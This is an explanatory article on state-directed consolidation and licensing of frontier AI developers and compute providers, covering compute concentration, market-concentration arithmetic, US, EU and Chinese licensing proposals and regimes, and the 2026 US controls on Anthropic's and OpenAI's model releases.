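# Government-directed consolidation and licensing of AI developers and compute providers

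## What state-directed consolidation is and how concentrated AI already is

State-directed consolidation occurs when a government deliberately reduces the number of independent firms in an industry or shifts the industry's capacity into fewer hands. In artificial intelligence, it concerns two overlapping groups of firms, frontier developers and compute providers. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Compute providers own or operate large amounts of compute, the computing power (mostly from specialised chips in data centres) that developers need to train and run their models. Google belongs to both groups. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all their compute.

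A government can pursue consolidation openly, by ordering a merger, or through rules that never mention the number of firms. The useful test for any measure is therefore whether fewer independent firms remain after the government uses it.

### What falls outside the term

Ordinary safety regulation sets rules for AI developers but doesn't limit their number, so any developer that complies can keep operating. Third Way, a US think tank, says these rules usually include whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports, and transparency reports with risk assessments. It also describes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models and works with some developers on a voluntary basis. Safety rules can still unintentionally reduce the number of developers, because compliance costs weigh more on small firms than on large ones.

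Firms also merge without government direction, as when SpaceX, the rocket company, bought the AI developer xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI. The deal did not reduce the number of frontier developers, since xAI only changed owners. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, before the purchase xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of the compute it used.

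Full state ownership is also distinct from consolidation. A government could buy one developer and leave its competitors alone, or reduce the number of developers from five to two without owning a share in any of them. Nationalisation is still an instrument of consolidation because a state that owns several firms can merge them.

### Why governments want it

Governments and their advisers give five main reasons for wanting fewer, larger or more closely supervised AI firms. The first is security, because a powerful model is easier to guard against theft when there are fewer sites and fewer copies. The second is scale, because some believe only very large firms can afford to develop frontier models. According to GRIP's *A new era for EU Merger control?*, the draft merger guidelines that the European Commission published on 30 April 2026 would give companies more room to rely on industrial scale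 and resilience. The third is national independence, which is prominent in China. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes how procurement mandates and tax breaks there guarantee a minimum of demand for domestic chips. The fourth is slowing a race, since a developer with fewer rivals may feel able to spend longer on testing, though it is disputed whether having fewer developers is safer. The fifth is easier supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, observes that knowledge of the models' strengths and weaknesses is mainly held inside the frontier labs. A ministry therefore depends on each lab it oversees and might prefer to oversee fewer of them. These aims conflict with each other. For example, a government that seeks "unchallenged global technological dominance", a Trump administration phrase quoted in *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026), has little reason to want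 a slower race.

### The instruments, from lightest to heaviest

The table ranks the instruments by how much choice they leave to the firm.

| Instrument | What the government does | How fewer firms could result |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Forbids an activity to anyone without its legal permission | It refuses applicants, or sets conditions that only a few can meet |
| Capacity control | Limits, allocates or sets conditions on the compute that each firm may build, buy or use | Firms without an allocation cannot train large models |
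| Preferred-firm designation | Names chosen firms, which then receive money, compute, contracts or faster permits | Firms outside the list pay more, wait longer and fall behind |
| Directed merger | Orders or arranges a merger, or makes it hard to refuse | Two firms become one |
| State shareholding | Takes shares, sometimes a golden share: a small or symbolic holding with a veto over named decisions | The state can push for a merger from inside, or veto a sale it dislikes |
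| Compulsory order | Tells a firm what to supply, to whom and in what order | Capacity moves to the firms that the state favours |
| Nationalisation | Takes ownership of the whole firm | The state combines the firms it owns |

The US Defense Production Act of 1950, the best-known legal basis for compulsory orders, lets the president prioritise contracts, allocate materials and support production for national defence.

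The ranking is rough. A golden share that covers only the sale of the company may constrain its managers less than a tight cap on chips. The table also has no row for de facto licensing, in which firms wait for government approval although no law openly requires it. This can have the same effect as a licence, but there is no statute to read and often no formal refusal to appeal.

The United States and China both already use some of the lighter instruments. Chen finds that the US government reduces the financial risk of building data centres and energy infrastructure, opens foreign markets to US-aligned AI infrastructure and buys equity stakes in key firms of the AI supply chain. According to Yu, China follows the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The state plans energy, data centres and chip supply, then invites firms to compete. Yu calls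 the result "managed pluralism", which differs from consolidation because the state directs the industry heavily but still wants many firms in it.

### Where a state can take hold

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights, which are random before training. Training software gives the model a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the next prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and on tasks that people or programs can score. Engineers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform, counted in FLOP. After training, the weights stay fixed, and whoever has them can run the model. Running a finished model is called inference.

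Finished weights are a poor point of control because anyone with access to the file can copy it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Physical inputs are easier to find, count and withhold.

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has disclosed that its top four or five customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI. A government could therefore trace about half of those sales by asking five companies about their purchases. Governments can also control the machines that make chips. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank that favours tight export controls, argues that US and allied restrictions on chipmaking equipment keep Huawei and other Chinese firms from producing AI chips at scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute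 as Nvidia in 2026, which is consistent with this claim.

Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI counted just over 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, with a combined capacity equal to about 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. The percentage is rough because the count includes sites that are still under construction. Inspectors could visit 60 sites, but they would miss most of the world's compute, which is in smaller facilities.

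Electricity gives governments a third means of control over AI. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares the 2025 figure to the consumption of roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Supplying that much power requires grid connections and often new power stations, which public authorities usually have to approve. Yu writes that China's planners treat servers and power plants as a single category of infrastructure, and since 2022 a national programme has moved computing from the crowded east to western provinces with cheap land and power.

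Final training runs and total computing capacity are both imprecise targets for regulation. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the other half to run its models for users. Epoch AI's earlier work found that, in 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments and a smaller part to final training runs. A government that monitors only final runs therefore sees a small part of what a developer does, while a cap on total capacity also restricts the service that customers use.

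### Who holds the compute now

Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. This measure ignores how well a chip performs on real work. Google alone held around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25 per cent of the world total, most of it in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta owned about 10 per cent.

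Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rented abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to about 8 or 9 per cent. Epoch AI's separate analysis of customs records, which tracks where chips have ended up since 2022 and includes China's own production, gives about 10 per cent for China and 72 per cent for the United States.

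The firms that build frontier models often use compute owned by other firms. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 cover five of the top developers, all American. The last column gives each developer's share of the five-firm total.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% confidence interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
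| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five together probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute. The rest served smaller developers, advertising and recommendation systems, and other kinds of AI.

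Measured by compute, that leaves five frontier developers in the United States. For China, Epoch AI refers to six leading AI firms, and in a study of job advertisements it names six of the most notable: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Whether all six belong at the frontier is debatable. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But Fortune (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the best US models at least six months earlier than many observers expected. A fair count is five American developers and between one and six Chinese ones, depending on how strictly one reads "at or near" the frontier.

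AI development may become more concentrated without government involvement. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal moved capacity from the smallest of the five to a larger one, though both companies still exist. Epoch AI's deliberately simple projection assumes that the top two developers start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples. They then double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 per cent within five. Growth that fast may not last, but Anthropic's compute spending was still rising about fourfold a year in the third quarter of 2026. Any estimate of how much a government has consolidated AI therefore has to exclude the consolidation that the market was already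 producing.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. The index approaches zero in a market of many tiny firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Squaring gives large firms disproportionate weight.

Suppose five firms hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of a market. The squares of their shares are 900, 625, 400, 225 and 100, which add up to an HHI of 2,250. If the two smallest firms merge, their combined share of 25 per cent contributes 625 to the index, where their separate shares contributed 325, so the HHI rises by 300 to 2,550. A merger of firms with shares a and b always adds 2ab, here 2 × 15 × 10 = 300.

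The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, from the merger guidelines it issued with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2023, turns the index into a legal test. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 per cent of the market. Companies can rebut the presumption with evidence. The merger in the example would be presumed illegal because it crosses both index thresholds, although the merged firm would hold only 25 per cent of the market. Both agencies confirmed in February 2025, under the new administration, that the guidelines stay in effect, according to JD Supra's *Here to Stay?*. Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, quotes an FTC lawyer who says that the agency relies on them for mergers in AI. Enforcement has since loosened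 somewhat. Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026) describes faster reviews and a new willingness to accept promises about future conduct instead of blocking a deal.

The invented shares are close to the real ones. Squaring the five developers' shares of their combined compute gives an HHI of about 2,220, and a merger of Meta's lab with SpaceXAI would add about 330. This overstates the concentration, since it leaves out every Chinese developer and all the smaller ones, and a court would probably define the market by sales rather than by chips. The HHI for ownership of compute is lower, at around 1,200 if Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle split their combined 36 per cent evenly. Those three would then contribute about 430 points, Google's 25 per cent share contributes 625, Meta's 10 per cent contributes 100, and the many small owners add little. An uneven split would raise the total somewhat. A merger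 of Google and Meta would still meet the second test, because the merged firm would own 35 per cent of the compute and the HHI would rise by 500 points.

The HHI treats Anthropic as fully independent, although Anthropic rents its machines from companies such as Google, Amazon and SpaceXAI, which also develop AI models. A government could gain a good deal of influence over such a developer by controlling its compute providers, without changing the HHI. If the US government instead wanted two of the five to merge, its own agencies would start by presuming the merger illegal.

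## Licensing AI developers by law

Licensing can reduce the number of AI developers without any merger for a competition authority to review, because a firm that fails to get a licence has to stop. *The AI regulator's toolbox*, an online catalogue of policy options, describes a licence requirement for training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds. Registration requires a firm to file its details, and an audit rule requires it to pay an outsider to check its work. Both are weaker than licensing because neither lets an official refuse permission. By late 2026, Congress had passed no law that licenses AI developers, and much of what it had debated would require only reports and audits.

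### The steps of a licence, and where each limits entry

Every licensing law needs a trigger that decides who must apply. Training compute is the easiest to check in advance because engineers know roughly how many operations a run will take. The usual figure in US bills is 10²⁶ operations, about a month's work for 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, though. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, with a way to update it. A capability trigger, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon, is closer to what legislators worry about, but a developer can measure that ability only after spending most of the training budget. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, would base the trigger on the firm instead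 of the model, for example on its total yearly spending on AI research or compute. A revenue test is also based on the firm, but it misses a well-funded lab that has nothing to sell yet.

The law then has to say who issues licenses, either an existing department or a new agency. A small office with a backlog delays every applicant, and the delay hurts a start-up that depends on its investors' money far more than it hurts Google.

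The heaviest requirements usually come at the application stage. An applicant might have to submit test results, prove that it can protect its model weights from theft, and show a plan for shutting a model down. Some of these costs rise with the size of the firm, but others, such as a secure facility or a team of specialists who attack the model to find its weaknesses, are much the same for everyone. These fixed costs are easier to bear for a firm with more customers to spread them over.

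Even after developers obtain licences, the conditions attached can drive some of them out of the market. A condition that forbids open-weight release would hurt the many smaller firms that adapt other companies' models. Inspections and renewals add to running costs. Suspending a licence may delay one product at a company that sells several models but close a company that sells only one. Flat fines also affect smaller companies more.

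A law can also limit the number of licences directly, as it does for radio frequencies, which are scarce, but not for driving, where everyone who passes the test gets a licence. None of the texts compared below sets a quota for developers, so any fall in their number would have to result from licensing costs, delays or refusals.

### The American proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. They may not release the system until they comply, and publishing the weights counts as a release. Each day of violation carries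 a penalty of at least $1 million.

The bill contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before going to market, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it would bar models until they met such criteria. Testing is compulsory, and officials give the developer a report on the system's risks, but a developer that has cooperated may release a model that did badly. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme", because developers must supply information and face penalties if they refuse. That description seems fair, since the Energy Secretary decides which materials the programme needs and could delay a release by asking for more.

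Under the bill, any licensing of developers would come later. Within 360 days the Secretary would recommend a permanent system to Congress, including licensing requirements. The programme would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill would probably affect the number of firms by covering small companies as well as large ones. A small company that substantially modifies a very large open-weight model for sale would face the same minimum fine as Google.

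The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) grades developers more finely, sorting them into tiers that each carry the duties of the tiers below. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led its introduction in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

| Tier | Test | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
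| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Undergo an assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

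The registration duty is weaker than a licence because the bill gives the official who receives a developer's statement no ground for refusing it. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file and a paid fee, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file pays $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size.

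The bill does create a licence for auditors, called independent verification organisations. To get one, an auditor must show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It can lose the licence if the models it has verified turn out to be unsafe. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this approach, welcomes the scheme as a competitive market of verifiers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on barriers to entry among verifiers, but the bill does not require a similar report on competition among developers.

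A model can stay on the market after a bad assessment. The verifier recommends corrections, the developer replies within 14 days, and the public gets a redacted report. To stop a model, the Commerce Secretary has to issue an emergency order on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, after which the Secretary can renew it on fresh findings. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators face up to ten years in prison. Fathom would like the government to have powers it can use earlier than an emergency order.

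As the text has evolved, the heaviest duty has shifted towards the biggest firms. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes a June discussion draft that required every large frontier developer to hire a licensed verifier. Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the draft set the threshold at $500 million in yearly revenue, which covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All five would probably also fall in the July bill's top tier, some of them because their parent companies' revenue and spending count. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so it could remove firms from coverage, but new firms would be covered only if they grew past the thresholds. The bill also slightly penalises merging, because two large developers that combine may cross into the top tier.

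Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the new version would override only those state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. None of the reported changes would license developers. Because stricter state laws would remain in force, developers would still have several sets of rules to satisfy.

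A much stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. After that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, which amounts to a licence for each product. Individuals who break the rules would risk up to 20 years in prison. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

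The definition of superintelligence affects which models the bill would ban and which a regulator could license. The sponsors' summary of 3 September included systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their release when they introduced the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. Under the broader wording, a regulator might have to forbid some models that it could approve under the narrower one. If the bill's pause stopped new training but left existing products on sale, it would also shield current developers from newcomers for as long as it lasted. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

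ControlAI, a campaign group, has worked out licensing in the most detail, starting with its 2024 plan *A Narrow Path*. Its brief for lawmakers in any country proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that would license developers above set levels of compute and general intelligence, and supervise them before, during and after development. The regulator could halt training runs and revoke licences permanently. The group's American brief adds a licence for each application, so that a company can't build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use of it. ControlAI would also ban certain dangerous behaviours in models of any size, including those from developers below the licensing thresholds.

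| Text | What a developer needs before release | What it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Participation in government tests, with no pass mark | Compulsory testing |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A published report; for large developers, also a registration | Reports and audits, with licences for auditors only |
| FRONTIER Act, November rewriting as reported | The same, with further disclosure and audits on self-improvement | Reports and audits |
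| Sanders–Casar bill | Federal approval of the system, once the pause ends | A licence, plus a ban on superintelligence |
| *A Narrow Path* and ControlAI's briefs | A regulator's licence for the developer, and more for each application | A licence |

### Duties without a licence in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models without requiring developers to get approval before release. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of knowing that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

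The European Commission's powers apply once a model has been released. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can therefore still remove a firm, but it has to act first and give reasons, whereas a licensing law would make the firm apply and wait for permission. Meta used this freedom in 2025, when it declined to sign the Commission's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Under a licensing law, a company that refused the regulator's preferred way of complying might never have received permission. The EU's lower compute threshold covers more firms than the American bills would, but those firms mainly face paperwork and testing and do not have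 to wait for approval.

### China's filing regime

China has the closest thing to a working licence. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, any company that offers the public a generative AI service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Chinese law treats a filing as less than a licence, but in practice a company doesn't launch such a service until the filing goes through.

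The company first tests its own service against a technical standard. The 2024 version called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers to a sample of 1,000 had to be acceptable. Acceptable largely means politically and legally safe. A provincial office of the regulator then reviews the documents and tries out the service, and the national office makes the final decision. An application built on a model that has already been through the process needs only a lighter registration, and companies that use AI internally don't need to file.

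China's approval requirement has not consolidated the industry into a handful of AI companies. The regulator counted 302 approved services by the end of 2024 and 611 by the start of November 2025, when the total was still rising. The number of Chinese developers near the frontier is far smaller, because one company can file several services and many filings are specialised tools that companies adapted from someone else's open-weight model. The regulator publishes approvals but not refusals, so the number of companies that gave up is unknown.

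The regime's design explains much of this. It sets no quota, and it tests what the service says to the public, which a modest company can fix with filters and a few months of work. It doesn't require a secure data centre or a large research staff. It does shut out foreign firms, though OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models out of mainland China partly by choice. This fits Yu's picture of a state that steers the industry closely while keeping many firms in it.

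### How a compliance cost limits entry

In Cournot competition, a standard economic model, a cost that is the same for every firm can reduce the number of firms even if officials never refuse a license application. Each firm in the model chooses how much to produce while taking its rivals' output as given, and the price falls as total output rises.

Let the price be a − Q, where Q is the total output of all firms, and let each unit cost c to produce. A firm that makes q units while its rivals make R earns (a − c − q − R) × q. Its profit is highest when a − c − 2q − R = 0. If there are n identical firms, the rivals together make (n − 1)q, and solving for q gives

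q = (a − c)/(n + 1).

Total output is n times this amount, so the price exceeds unit cost by the same (a − c)/(n + 1). Each firm's profit is this margin times its output, or ((a − c)/(n + 1))².

If every firm must also pay a fixed compliance cost F to stay in business, firms enter as long as their profit before paying it covers F. When a − c = 100, each of nine firms earns (100/10)² = 100, so a compliance cost of 100 supports exactly nine firms. If the cost rises to 400, only four can survive, because (100/5)² = 400. The margin doubles from 10 to 20, and total output falls from 90 to 80. Because n + 1 is inversely proportional to the square root of F, a fourfold rise in F cuts n + 1 in half.

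The model omits differences between real developers, which vary in size and sell different products, and some of which give their AI models away. Developers compete more by racing to build better AI models than by choosing how much to produce, and several rent their compute from rivals. Because the model contains no accidents, it also excludes the harm that a licence might prevent and the customers who might trust a licensed product more. It also omits foreign firms outside the licence.

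The model's biggest omission for AI is that compliance costs come on top of an enormous development cost. If developing a frontier system costs 250 in the same units, the market supports five firms earning 278 each, because a sixth would reduce earnings to 204 each. A licence that adds 20 to the cost leaves all five in the market, while one that adds 30 drives out the fifth. Whether a modest compliance cost consolidates the industry therefore depends on how close the weakest developer already is to leaving, which can't be determined from the rule alone.

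### Licences as protection for incumbents

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Critics suspected OpenAI of trying to protect its own market. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, argued later that year that some large companies were stoking fear of AI to win rules that would burden open-source rivals. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue that a rule which serves one goal can damage another, so a demanding licence might reduce some risks while entrenching the firms that can afford it. They also doubt that governments have the technical capacity to decide which models deserve approval.

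The entry model suggests that the suspicion is justified when newcomers pay more than incumbents do. If every firm pays the same cost of 400, the four surviving firms each earn 400, spend 400 and gain nothing from their rivals' absence. Now suppose a young industry has four firms that each bear a cost of 100. Without a licensing law, others would join until there were nine firms and no profit remained. If the law makes each newcomer spend 400, a fifth firm would earn only 278, so it stays out and each of the original four keeps 300. An incumbent should therefore want exemptions for existing models, or conditions that match what it already does. This makes the clauses on transition and existing practice more important to examine than the size of the burden.

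In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. That is hard to reconcile with the accusation that he consistently planned to use licences against competitors, though OpenAI may have liked the idea while it was well ahead and lost interest later. The large developers now seem more comfortable with lighter rules. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose California district covers much of Silicon Valley, named disclosure, transparency and third-party audits as measures that both the big developers and safety advocates support. Large companies can also easily absorb the cost of complying with such rules.

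The usual reply to the capture argument is that thresholds exempt small firms. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses only on a "handful of companies". This is a good reply on cost. If audits and compliance staff cost a developer $20 million a year, for example, they would cost $60 million over the bill's 36-month window, or 6 per cent of the $1 billion the developer must have spent on AI before the audit duty applies. A newcomer that can raise $1 billion can probably raise another $60 million. A fixed compute threshold is less dependable because it covers more firms as training gets cheaper.

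The reply is less convincing on delay and refusal, because an exemption ends just when a newcomer becomes a serious competitor. If each model needed approval, as Sanders and Casar propose, a new developer might have no income while its first frontier model awaited a decision, and established companies would keep selling models already approved.

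## Approval without a licensing law: US controls on model releases in 2026

Sanders and Casar would require developers to get federal approval for each advanced model. Congress had passed no such law by June 2026, but that month two American developers had to wait for the government's agreement before giving wide access to their models. Anthropic withdrew its two newest models after an order from the Commerce Department, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at officials' request.

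### The June executive order

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, traces the process to April. That month Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had breakthrough cybersecurity abilities, which hackers could also use. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing such models before release.

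The framework starts with a classified benchmark of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

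The order puts the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes. The public would therefore wait longer than 30 days if a developer used the whole period, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners can have exclusive access.

Section 3(c) bars reading the framework as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but this disclaimer applies only to the section that creates the framework. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. It also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that felt forced to take part couldn't sue based on the disclaimer.

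According to the Hoover Institution, a US think tank, the order was a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had withdrawn. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks.

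### How an export order stopped a domestic release

Late on Friday 12 June, ten days after the signing, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had barred the company from giving any foreign national access to the models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff.

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic said that officials were worried about reported jailbreaks, or ways of getting around a model's safety controls, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) identifies the most likely legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Commerce Department its main power over goods and technology with both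 civilian and military uses.

Under that act, giving technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export. The act also lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Officials have often sent these "is informed" letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about named customers in China. The letter to Anthropic, if it was one of these, covered every foreign national in the world.

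An order that broad can halt sales to Americans too. AI companies typically know a customer's email address and payment card but not their citizenship, so a company that must exclude foreigners overnight may have to exclude everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises developers to consider whether they now need controls based on users' nationality. The ban on foreign staff could do even more damage at a lab with many foreign researchers, who could no longer work on their own model. Other developers therefore have a good reason to show officials a model before launch, since a surprise order afterwards would do them much more harm.

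The order's legal basis is less secure than its practical effect. Fable's customers receive answers to their questions, not the weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has in the past advised that selling computing services over the internet is not in itself an export of the software involved. Just Security describes the "is informed" power as covering activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. If the order rested on that power, the department would need to connect a jailbreak to such weapons. Outsiders can't check whether it did without the order's text.

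In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. Unlike that rule, the June order restricted the use of a model as well as the transfer of its weights, but it applied to only one company.

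### What a court could review

The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A developer therefore can't challenge an export order in court on the grounds that it was arbitrary or that the department skipped public consultation. It can still argue that the order violated the Constitution, such as its protection of free speech, or that officials plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave them.

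The second argument is hard to win. A unit of Esquel, a clothing manufacturer that the department had put on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour in China, made it before the federal appeals court in Washington in 2022. The court refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown the extreme legal error required. A challenge to the Anthropic order might have been stronger, given the doubts about whether using a model is an export at all, but Anthropic would have been without its newest models while it argued the case.

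The controls lasted 18 days. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted them and that access would start to return the next day. In the notice, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the company didn't explain what had changed or say whether it had agreed to anything in exchange.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Anthropic's two models were still offline. It had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. No public order required OpenAI to delay a broad release, but at the government's request it limited the launch to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman posted that this was "bad news" and that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

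The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the White House declined to publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. OpenAI and other American labs work with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, so a ban on sharing could remove one of the few outside checks on them.

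### The accord and the task force

On 29 September the administration added a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the six signatories promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI compute, did not sign. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it.

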